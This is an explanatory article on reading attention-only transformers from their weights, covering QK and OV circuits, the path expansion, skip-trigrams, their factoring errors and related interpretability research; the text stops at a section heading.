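# Reading attention-only transformers from their weights: QK and OV circuits, skip-trigrams and induction heads

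## What an attention-only transformer is, and why its weights can be multiplied together

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. Given some text, it returns a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. An ordinary transformer alternates attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. An attention-only transformer leaves out the MLP layers. Researchers study it because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary transformer.

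Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic worked out how to read attention-only transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They multiplied the weight matrices of small models together and got tables showing which words make which other words more likely. Much of this work, though not all, is weight-only analysis, which draws conclusions about a network from its parameters without computing its output on any input.

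They hoped that reverse engineering would eventually reveal the unforeseen and sometimes harmful behaviour that developers and users otherwise discover by chance, in some cases years after a model is trained. They built on the circuits project, in which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described vision networks as features connected by weights. They also built on the logit lens, which applies a language model's final output step to its intermediate layers. They credited *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) with an earlier analysis of attention networks as sums over paths.

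### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 in the 2021 models. In the algebra, each token is a "one-hot" vector, a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary. The number is 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else.

The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns this long list into a shorter vector, typically of 768 numbers in these models. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector just picks out one of its columns, so $W_E$ amounts to a dictionary with one vector per token. From then on the model keeps one vector for each position in the text. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its output back to them, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts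 the vector at each position into 50,000 logits, one score for each token that might come next. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against any other token by $e$, or about 2.7. A forward pass is one complete run of the model on an input, from tokens to logits.

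### What an attention head does

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, each with four matrices of its own. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. To compute its output there, a head goes through these steps:

1. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the present position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ from each position $j$ up to and including the present one.
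2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key as a score, and applies softmax to the scores. The resulting weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one over $j$. They are the head's attention pattern.
3. It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ from each of those positions and averages the values, using the attention pattern as weights.
4. It multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

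In one line, the head's output is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The head reads from a source token at position $j$ and writes to a destination token at position $i$. For example, if the destination token is "it" and the head gives weight 0.8 to an earlier "cat" and 0.2 to "the", the head writes 0.8 times what it extracts from "cat" plus 0.2 times what it extracts from "the".

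Program code usually hides how separate the heads are. It stacks their results into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix, which is faster. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into one block per head and got the same answer as a plain sum, so one can study each head as an independent addition to the residual stream. The matrices have these shapes in a typical model from the paper:

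| Matrix | Converts | Size (rows × columns) |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | one-hot token to residual stream | 768 × 50,000 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | residual stream to query, key, value | 64 × 768 |
| $W_O$ | averaged value to residual stream | 768 × 64 |
| $W_U$ | residual stream to logits | 50,000 × 768 |

An ordinary transformer also has MLP layers and LayerNorm. An MLP layer multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get the inputs of its neurons (typically four neurons for each dimension of the residual stream), passes each input through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the residual stream. LayerNorm rescales the vector that a layer takes as input. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the numbers in a range that makes training stable.

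### Why a single weight means nothing

Suppose the entry in row 12, column 400 of a head's $W_V$ is 0.31. This number connects the 400th coordinate of the residual stream to the 12th coordinate of that head's value vector. The coordinates are arbitrary and need not stand for anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, and change the weights without changing the model's behavior.

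Researchers had met a version of this problem in image-recognition networks. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared interpreting a network's weights to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights are like machine instructions, which make little sense until the reader knows what the values in the registers stand for. To understand a weight, the reader similarly needs to know what the neurons it connects represent. The researchers found this out using feature visualization, which generates an image showing what a neuron responds to. They likened the technique to naming variables automatically.

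The residual stream has no neurons to visualize, but each entry of a transformer's one-hot input vectors and output logits corresponds to a particular token in the vocabulary. The 2021 paper therefore multiplies the matrices along a path through the model to get a single matrix that maps input tokens to output logits. The multiplication sums over the intermediate coordinates, which don't correspond to individual tokens.

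Multiplying the weights along a route is valid if every step is linear. If $y = Bx$ and $z = Cy$, then $z = (CB)x$ for every $x$, so the single matrix $CB$ can replace both steps. A nonlinear function between the steps breaks this. Suppose two neurons receive $x$ and $-x$, each outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and their outputs are added. The sum is $|x|$, but multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products gives $1 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 1 = 0$, which would mean the output doesn't depend on $x$.

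This happens in real networks. Voss and colleagues often worked with "expanded weights", products of adjacent weight matrices that ignore the nonlinear steps or replace them with linear ones. For many neurons, these revealed a simple structure. But boundary detectors respond to a change between coarse and fine texture in either direction. The two directions cancelled in the expanded weights, which therefore showed almost no influence from neurons that mattered a good deal.

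Removing the MLP layers removes the nonlinear neurons, which cause most of this problem. The only nonlinear operations left between token and logit are the softmax inside each attention pattern and the division by the spread in LayerNorm. The softmax sets only how much a destination token draws on each source token. The matrix product $W_O W_V$, which is the same for every text, determines what the head extracts from those tokens and writes. The paper therefore splits each head into a QK circuit, for where it attends, and an OV circuit, for what it writes. Elhage and colleagues folded LayerNorm's fixed parts into neighbouring matrices and left the division as a variable scale factor. They also ignored biases, the constants that many networks add after a multiplication, since an extra dimension that always equals one can do the same job.

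By contrast, they described dropping the MLP layers as a very substantive change. It let them study attention by itself, but they also said they had had much less success in understanding MLP layers.

### The models

The paper's examples are models with zero, one and two attention layers. Most have 12 heads per layer, each of dimension 64, which gives a residual stream of width 12 × 64 = 768. One example has 32 heads of dimension 128, and so a width of 4,096. The models take up to 2,048 tokens at a time, and a head can attend to any earlier position in that window.

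These models add sinusoidal position vectors only to the inputs that are multiplied by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Many transformers instead add a position vector to each token's embedding at the start, so the residual stream carries a mixture of the two. In these models, position can affect where a head attends, but the values the head moves contain no position vectors. This simplifies the algebra, because an embedding's contribution to the logits depends only on the token, and one table serves for all 2,048 positions.

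### The zero-layer model

With no layers at all, the model embeds the present token and immediately unembeds it:

$$T = W_U W_E$$

The product is a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix. Each column corresponds to a current token, each row corresponds to a possible next token, and each entry is a logit. Nothing moves information between positions, so the prediction after "Barack" is the same whatever text comes before it.

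The best such a model can do is to learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a present token $a$, the average penalty is

$$-\sum_b P(b \mid a)\, \log p(b \mid a)$$

where $P$ is the true frequency in the training text and $p$ the model's probability. This is smallest when $p$ equals $P$, and the logits that achieve it are $\log P(b \mid a)$, plus any constant for that column. To take invented figures, if "Obama" follows "Barack" 80% of the time, a comma 15% and "H" 5%, then the ideal logits are −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00, and softmax turns them back into exactly those percentages.

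The model can only approximate this ideal, because the table has to factor through 768 dimensions. The full table has 2.5 billion entries, while $W_U$ and $W_E$ together hold about 77 million numbers, or about 3% as many. Elhage and colleagues note the parallel with early word embeddings, many of which amount to a similar compression of a log-likelihood matrix, as Levy and Goldberg observed in 2014. Because of the compression, the table may describe the language somewhat inaccurately, but it still describes the model exactly, since every entry is the logit that the model would output. This holds even with LayerNorm, because its only possible inputs are the 50,000 embeddings, which can be normalized in advance. To find out what the model predicts after "Barack", one can look up that token's column instead of running the model.

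The name "unembedding" is slightly misleading. Under this formula, if $W_U$ undid $W_E$, the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

### The same product in larger models

$W_U W_E$ also appears in every larger transformer, as the contribution of the "direct path" from the embedding down the residual stream to the logits. There it no longer has to represent the whole bigram table, because other parts of the model predict some of the same regularities. Elhage and colleagues found that it often represents patterns that more general grammatical rules leave out, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

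So it is risky to read the direct path of a larger model as a list of likely word pairs. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, give an example from a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer. For the token "IN", the largest entry in the direct-path table is for "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the model's training text. Contributions from the other paths mostly swamp this entry, so it barely changes the final probabilities, and any effect it does have makes the predictions worse. In a zero-layer model, there would be no other paths to outweigh such an entry, and training would push it down directly.

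In full-size models, much of the bigram knowledge seems to be stored outside the direct path. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to a billion parameters for the smallest set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions with all other weights set to zero. Their search kept the embedding, unembedding and LayerNorm parameters, so zeroing everything else would have left only the direct path. The direct path alone was not enough, because the match with true bigram predictions kept improving until about 10 million further weights were active, whatever the size of the model. The largest share of those weights was in the first MLP layer.

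The location is somewhat uncertain because the search favoured the first MLP layer even in an untrained model with random weights. The ablation results are more convincing, since removing these weights from a fully trained model badly damaged its predictions, even where they made up less than 0.2% of the parameters.

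## The QK and OV matrices and the path expansion

An attention head has four weight matrices, but they act in two pairs. Queries and keys come first. In terms of the residual stream, the dot product that scores position $j$ for position $i$ is

$$q_i^T k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$$

The head uses $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only to compute attention scores, so they affect the model only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, called the QK matrix. This matrix takes two residual vectors and returns their attention score. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed.

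Values and outputs pair up in the same way. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are plain numbers, so $W_O$ can move inside the weighted sum:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The OV matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ maps the residual vector at a source position to the vector the head would write if it gave that position all of its attention.

Queries, keys and values are therefore only intermediate results. Models compute them because this takes less computation than using the merged matrices. In a model of width 768 with heads of dimension 64, multiplying a vector by $W_V$ and then by $W_O$ takes about 98,000 multiplications, while multiplying it by the merged $W_{OV}$ takes about 590,000. McCormick (2025), in a tutorial on merging these matrices, gives figures of 1 million and 16 million for a larger model.

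*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the products to $W_Q W_K^T$ and $W_V W_O$. It also divides each score by the square root of the head dimension, a step that is standard in transformers but that the 2021 paper leaves out. For a head of dimension 64, this has the same effect as dividing every entry of $W_Q$ by 8, so the algebra doesn't change.

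The two parts are independent in the formula, since changing $W_{OV}$ does not affect where the head attends, and changing $W_{QK}$ does not affect what the head would write from any given source. But training adjusts both matrices to reduce the same loss, so we should expect them to suit each other in a trained head.

### Changes that cancel out

The entries of $W_Q$ mean nothing by themselves, even if the coordinates of the residual stream stay fixed. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, and replace $W_Q$ with $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^T W_K$. The new product is

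$$(M W_Q)^T (M^{-1})^T W_K = W_Q^T\, M^T (M^T)^{-1}\, W_K = W_Q^T W_K$$

This changes every query and key but leaves every score the same. The simplest case doubles all the queries and halves all the keys. A more complicated $M$ could mix the 64 coordinates so thoroughly that the old and new $W_Q$ look unrelated.

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) gives the corresponding transformation for values and outputs. Replacing $W_V$ with $S^{-1} W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O S$ leaves $W_O W_V$ unchanged. $S$ can change any individual entry of the separate matrices, but some of the information in them survives. For example, the output of $W_V$ depends on at most 64 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, and no choice of $S$ changes which ones.

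Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ normally contain no further redundancy. If two sets of weights for an attention layer give the same output on every possible input, they can differ only by invertible changes like those above and by the order of the heads. The proof assumes that each product has the highest rank its factors allow and that no two heads in a layer share a QK matrix. Randomly initialized weights almost always meet these conditions, but a trained head could in principle violate them. For instance, if its $W_{OV}$ shrank to zero, its $W_{QK}$ could be anything without affecting the output.

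The proof also uses the fact that if the heads have different QK matrices, their outputs can't cancel on every input unless all the OV matrices are zero. This matters for reading a layer one head at a time, because it means no head's output is always an exact combination of other heads' outputs. On ordinary text, though, two heads can still have nearly the same effect.

Newer architectures limit some of this freedom. In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but share keys and values to save memory. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, showed that because the heads in a group share one $W_K$, the same change $M$ must apply to all of them. Each head still has its own $W_{QK}$.

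Rotary position embeddings make more of a difference because they rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. There is effectively a different QK matrix for each distance between source and destination. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), this rules out many choices of $M$, but one can still scale $W_Q$ up and $W_K$ down, and the freedom in values and outputs is unaffected. The same paper points out that this scaling changes the gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each weight. Ranking heads by the size of these gradients could therefore give different results for two models that behave identically.

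### Tensor-product notation

A head does two things to the vectors it reads. It mixes positions, using the attention pattern, and it transforms each vector, using $W_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues wrote both at once with the tensor product symbol $\otimes$. If $x$ stands for the whole list of residual vectors, then

$$\big((A \otimes W)\,x\big)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

In $A \otimes W$, the matrix $A$ works across positions and $W$ works on the vector at each position. If $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W$ transforms every vector without moving anything between positions, and $A \otimes \mathrm{Id}$ averages vectors across positions without transforming them.

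For two positions, suppose the later one gives weight 0.8 to the earlier one and 0.2 to itself. The earlier one can only attend to itself. If we stack the two vectors into one long column, $A \otimes W$ is the ordinary matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0.8\,W & 0.2\,W \end{pmatrix}$$

With 2,048 positions of width 768, this matrix would have over 1.5 million rows, so nobody builds it. The notation is useful because of one rule, which lets each side multiply separately:

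$$(A \otimes W)(B \otimes V) = AB \otimes WV$$

A head computes values, averages them, and applies $W_O$. Reading from right to left, that is

$$(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V) = A \otimes W_O W_V$$

This is the earlier result again in one line.

### The one-layer model as a sum of paths

A one-layer model embeds the tokens, lets each head add its output to the residual stream, and unembeds the result. Written as a product, with one factor for each step and the first step on the right, the model is

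$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

The lone $\mathrm{Id}$ in the middle factor is the residual stream itself, which carries the embeddings past the heads unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)$$

The path expansion turns a product with one factor per step into a sum with one term for each route from input to output. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 13 terms. One is the direct path $W_U W_E$, which is the whole zero-layer model, and each of the others passes through a single head. The expansion is exact, apart from the LayerNorm scale factor before the unembedding, which multiplies all 13 terms at a position by the same number.

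It may help to write out the logits at a single position $i$, where $t_i$ is the one-hot vector of the token there:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\; t_j$$

The matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ is the head's OV circuit. Each column corresponds to a source token and each row to a possible next token. For each position $j$, the head adds the column for the token at $j$ to the logits, scaled by its attention weight on $j$.

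The attention scores can also be written in terms of tokens. In a one-layer model, the head reads embeddings directly, so $x_i = W_E t_i$, and the score is

$$x_i^T W_{QK}^h x_j = t_i^T \big(W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

The matrix in brackets is the QK circuit, with a row for each destination token and a column for each source token. Its entries are comparable only within a row because, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes, adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax output. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to put different rows on a common scale.

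The QK circuit also leaves out the position vectors that the 2021 models add to the inputs of queries and keys. With $p_i$ as the vector for position $i$, the full score has four parts:

$$(x_i + p_i)^T W_{QK} (x_j + p_j) = x_i^T W_{QK} x_j + x_i^T W_{QK} p_j + p_i^T W_{QK} x_j + p_i^T W_{QK} p_j$$

The QK circuit gives only the part that depends on the two tokens and not on where they are. The last part depends only on where they are, and it allows a head to attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token. Elhage and colleagues explained how this works for sinusoidal position vectors. Such a vector consists of pairs of the form $(\cos \omega j, \sin \omega j)$, each with its own frequency $\omega$. Rotating a pair by the angle $\omega$ turns the vector for position $j$ into the vector for position $j+1$. If $W_{QK}$ performs this rotation, the pair contributes

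$$\cos\big(\omega\,(i - j - 1)\big)$$

to the score, which is largest when $j = i - 1$. A single wave would peak again one full period further back. With several frequencies, the waves reinforce each other at the previous token and mostly disagree elsewhere.

### A worked example

Elhage and colleagues used the phrase "keep … in mind" to illustrate a skip-trigram, a rule by which an earlier token and the present one together make some next token more likely. A toy model with invented numbers can carry out this rule. Its vocabulary is "keep", "in" and "mind", and it has one head. $W_E$ and $W_U$ are both the identity, so the QK and OV circuits are just $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. With the tokens in that order,

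$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 4&0&0\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\\ 3&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 4 is the attention score from destination "in" to source "keep". The 3 is the amount the head adds to the logit of "mind" when it attends fully to "keep".

Given the input "keep in", the model makes its next prediction at the position of "in":

1. The scores are 4 for "keep" and 0 for "in" itself.
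2. Softmax gives "keep" a weight of $e^4/(e^4 + 1)$, or about 0.98, and leaves about 0.02 for "in".
3. The OV column for "keep" has a 3 in the row for "mind", and the column for "in" is all zeros. The head therefore adds 0.98 × 3, or about 2.95, to the logit of "mind".
4. The direct path is the identity, so it adds 1 to the logit of the present token, "in".

| Next token | Direct path | Head | Logit | Probability |
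|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12% |
| mind | 0 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 84% |

Without the head, "mind" would get only 21%.

The same model makes a less sensible prediction, "keep mind", one position earlier. The head can attend only to "keep" there, so "keep" gets a weight of 1 whatever its score, and the head adds 3 to "mind". The QK entry for this pair is zero, but a zero score doesn't mean zero attention, because softmax weights always sum to 1.

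The toy head also shows why one shouldn't read $W_Q$ alone. A head of dimension 1 can produce this $W_{QK}$ with $W_Q = (0, 2, 0)$ and $W_K = (2, 0, 0)$, with $(0, 4, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$, or with $(0, -1, 0)$ and $(-4, 0, 0)$. The entry for "in" in $W_Q$ changes in size and sign across these choices, but the nonzero entry of $W_{QK}$ is always 4.

### Freezing the attention pattern

The attention patterns $A^h$ in the path expansion depend on the tokens, so the logits are not a linear function of the tokens, even though the expansion looks linear. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this through a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. On the second run, each $t_j$ in the formula for the logits is multiplied only by constants, so the logits are linear in the tokens.

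This justifies splitting a prediction exactly into contributions from each source token through each head. On "keep in", the whole 2.95 came from "keep" through this one head. In a model with many heads and a long text, the contributions would likewise sum to the final logits. It also justifies reading the OV circuit without the QK circuit, because a source token has the same effect on any two destinations that give it the same weight.

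But the frozen model can't predict what would happen if the text changed. If "mind" replaces "in", the input is "keep mind". The row for "mind" in the QK circuit is all zeros, so the head splits its attention equally between the two tokens. It then adds 1.5 to the logit of "mind", while the model with its pattern frozen from "keep in" would still add 2.95. Freezing the pattern also doesn't explain why the head attended to "keep" in the first place.

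In much larger models, this second gap can hide most of what is interesting. Anthropic researchers use frozen attention patterns to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features contributed to its output on one prompt. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph correctly showed a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to this prediction, but it didn't show how the model picked that earlier token over all the others in the prompt.

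To fill the gap, the researchers went back to the QK matrix. If the residual vector at the destination is a sum of features $u_a$, and the one at the source is a sum of features $v_b$, then bilinearity splits the score into one term for each pair:

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_a \sum_b u_a^T\, W_{QK}\, v_b$$

The largest terms suggested that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of a chosen set of heads, without changing what those heads would write. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. This is good evidence that the features affected where the heads attended, since the rest of the computation could still change in response to the intervention.

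The experiment also shows how freezing attention patterns can distort a result. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but they needed fewer than half as many for the same effect when they froze the patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, which frozen heads can't do. Even the expanded scores don't fully explain an attention pattern, because a token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores.

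### Working with tables of 2.5 billion entries

Each QK or OV circuit is as large as the full bigram table, with 2.5 billion entries. Stored as ordinary 4-byte numbers, one table takes up 10 gigabytes, and a one-layer model with 12 heads has 24 of them. But each table is a product that passes through the head's 64 dimensions, so its rank is at most 64. That means every column is a combination of the same 64 columns. Elhage and colleagues recommend finding the narrowest point in a chain of matrices and splitting the product there. For the OV circuit this gives

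$$W_U W_O W_V W_E = \underbrace{(W_U W_O)}_{50{,}000 \times 64}\;\underbrace{(W_V W_E)}_{64 \times 50{,}000}$$

The two thin factors together contain 6.4 million numbers and take up about 26 megabytes. Each entry of their product is the dot product of a row of the left factor and a column of the right factor, which takes 64 multiplications to compute. For the QK circuit, the factors are $(W_Q W_E)^T$ and $W_K W_E$. Each token has a query and a key of 64 numbers, and the entry for two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key.

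A rank of 64 is low for a table of this size but still high for a person trying to interpret the head. By comparison, a single MLP neuron reads one direction and writes one direction, so its weights form a table of rank 1. Anthropic's description of HeadVis, a tool for visualizing attention heads, in the Transformer Circuits Thread lists high rank among the reasons heads are harder to visualize than neurons.

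Researchers often want the eigenvalues of these tables. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. (Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the matrix rotates as well.) For the OV circuit, they help to show whether a head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. Computing them directly for a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix would be extremely slow, but $AB$ and $BA$ always have the same nonzero eigenvalues. To see why, suppose that $ABv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda \neq 0$, and let $w = Bv$. Then

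$$BA\,w = B(ABv) = \lambda\, Bv = \lambda w$$

and $w$ can't be zero, since $Aw = \lambda v$. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$, and the same argument works in reverse. With $A = W_U W_O$ and $B = W_V W_E$, the product $BA$ is only 64 × 64. Its eigenvalues include all the nonzero ones of the full table, and the remaining 49,936 or more are zero. The time needed to compute eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of a matrix's width, so the small matrix takes about half a billion times fewer steps.

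In the toy model, $W_{OV}$ factors into $A = (0, 0, 3)^T$ and $B = (1, 0, 0)$, and $BA = 0$, so all the eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ are zero. This is expected for a head that maps "keep" to "mind" and maps no token to itself. If the head had instead raised the logit of "keep" by 3 when attending to "keep", $BA$ would be 3.

The shortcut doesn't work for the Frobenius norm, a common measure of a matrix's overall size, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the toy model, $AB$ has a norm of 3 and $BA$ has a norm of 0. Elhage and colleagues later found that their software had swapped the order when computing Frobenius norms. The bug made one diagram in the 2021 paper show less interaction between the heads of a two-layer model than there really was.

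## Skip-trigrams and copying in one-layer models

In a one-layer model, each head's QK and OV circuits both have a column for every source token. One entry from each circuit's column for the same source token together form what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. They write it as "A ... B C", where A is the source token, B is the destination token and C is the possible next token whose logit changes.

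In the skip-trigram "keep ... in mind", any number of tokens can come between "keep" and "in", but "mind" must come right after "in", because the model predicts the next token. The name comes from "skip-gram", a term Mikolov and colleagues used in their work on word embeddings.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion skip-trigrams per head. The head's two tables cover these with only 5 billion entries, because each QK entry for a source token such as "keep" combines with every OV entry for that token. Combining entries this way saves space, but it also forces the head to make certain mistakes.

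### Searching the tables

To find skip-trigrams, Elhage and colleagues picked a source token and listed the largest entries in its QK and OV columns. They normalized the token embeddings in advance, as one can in a zero-layer model. They chose source tokens with interesting entries, but also published unselected lists of the largest entries for several models.

The lists of destination tokens can be misleading because they rank scores down a column of the QK circuit, and those scores are comparable only within a row. Suppose "in" gives "keep" a score of 4 and every other token 0, while "of" gives every token a score of 9. Then "of" ranks first in the column for "keep", even though it spreads its attention evenly and "in" concentrates on "keep". Subtracting each row's average would fix this example, but not every case. The OV lists don't have this problem, because the entries in an OV column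 are logits for competing next tokens, which the final softmax compares.

### What the heads had learned

Most heads used a very large share of their capacity for copying. When such a head attends to a token, it raises the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. The QK circuit gives high scores mainly to source tokens that could plausibly come next.

Some of the copying involved markup languages. If "lambda" appeared earlier in a text, one skip-trigram makes the model more likely to predict it again after a dollar sign and a backslash, which begin a formula in the typesetting language LaTeX. Another does the same for "nbsp", the HTML code for a non-breaking space, after the characters ">&".

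A less obvious kind of copying arises because the tokenizer usually merges a space into the start of the next word. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but the tokenizer splits it into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, as at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark. Some heads partly specialize in these cases. They attend from "R" back to the token " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

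Other skip-trigrams encode facts. With "Israel" as the source and "K" as the destination, one head makes "nes" more likely, which is puzzling unless the reader knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling skip-trigrams into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions. Many skip-trigrams also depend on quirks of the tokenizer. For example, it collapses a run of spaces into one token, so a single token can show how far a line of code is indented.

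A few heads attend mainly by position. One of them attends to either the current token or the previous one. The QK circuit doesn't show this preference because it leaves out the position vectors, but the OV circuit still shows what the head writes once it attends to a token.

Elhage and colleagues describe the copying as a primitive form of in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict later parts better. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one-layer models have basic copying heads but lack the much greater in-context learning of two-layer models. These heads rely on fixed statistics about which words can follow which. The "Ralph" heads come a little closer to what two-layer models do, since they use an earlier occurrence of a word to complete a new one, but they can do this only for words whose fragments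 they learned in training.

### Errors that follow from the factoring

Suppose a head should raise "mind" after "keep ... in" and "bay" after "keep ... at". For a source token $a$, a destination $b$ and a next token $c$, its effect on the logit has the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

Here $f_1$ is the attention from $b$ to $a$, with the rest of the text held fixed, and $f_2$ is the OV entry. The destination token appears only in $f_1$ and the next token only in $f_2$, so the head can't pair particular destination tokens with particular next tokens. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that the OV circuit receives only the source token, which is half of the necessary information.

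For example, let "in" give "keep" an attention weight of 0.9 and let "at" give it 0.5. Let the OV entries for "keep" be 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay". The head then makes these additions to the logits:

| Text so far | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep ... in | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| keep ... at | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The head raises "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" along with the real phrases, "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". After "at", it raises "mind" more than "bay". Making the OV entry for "bay" larger than the one for "mind" would correct this, but the head would then favour "bay" after "in" too. Attention weights are never negative, so the head ranks the continuations in the same order for every destination.

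The direct path can help by favouring "bay" after "at" and "mind" after "in". But it depends only on the current token, so its effect is the same whether or not "keep" came earlier.

Elhage and colleagues found other errors of this kind in the expanded weights. One involved QCanvas, a class in the Qt programming library. Another involved the names Lloyd and Catherine, which probably appeared together in the training data in the name Catherine Lloyd Burns. The researchers chose these examples partly because they were interesting, but said that similar ones were very common.

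This is the paper's clearest example of a fault that is visible in the weights but would be hard to find from outside. Someone testing the model with prompts would have little reason to try "keep ... at mind", and would probably be baffled by the result if they did. With the tables, one can list the likely errors in advance and explain them.

But a table shows only one head's contribution, which the rest of the model may correct. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these errors reduce the model's prediction accuracy. Buck Shlegeris argued in the post *One layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* (2023) that one-layer models can compute things that no set of skip-trigrams can. In a comment on the post, Chris Olah, one of Elhage's coauthors, agreed that other heads or the bigrams might compensate for the errors in practice. He also pointed out that "keep ...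 in mind" and "keep ... in bay" are mechanistically equally genuine skip-trigrams. Identifying one of them as a bug requires knowing English or looking at the training text.

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan later trained small one-layer models on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates — May 2023*). These skip-trigrams had the same source token but different destinations, and the correct next token depended on the destination. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one across at least two heads.

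Two heads turned out to be enough for a large number of such skip-trigrams, with no errors at all. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah described the method in the July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). Applied to the phrases above, with invented logits, it works like this:

1. One head always attends from the present token to itself. From "in" it adds 3 to "mind", and from "at" it adds 3 to "bay".
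2. The other head attends to "keep" if "keep" is in the text, and writes nothing when it does so.
3. If "keep" is absent, this other head attends to the present token and subtracts exactly what its partner added.

The right continuation gains 3 when "keep" is in the text; otherwise, the two contributions cancel. Neither head contains "keep ... in mind" as a pair of large entries, because one never attends to "keep" and the other writes nothing when it does. Reading either head alone would therefore give the wrong idea of what the model does. The trained models were less tidy and divided the skip-trigrams between the two heads.

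### Testing a head for copying

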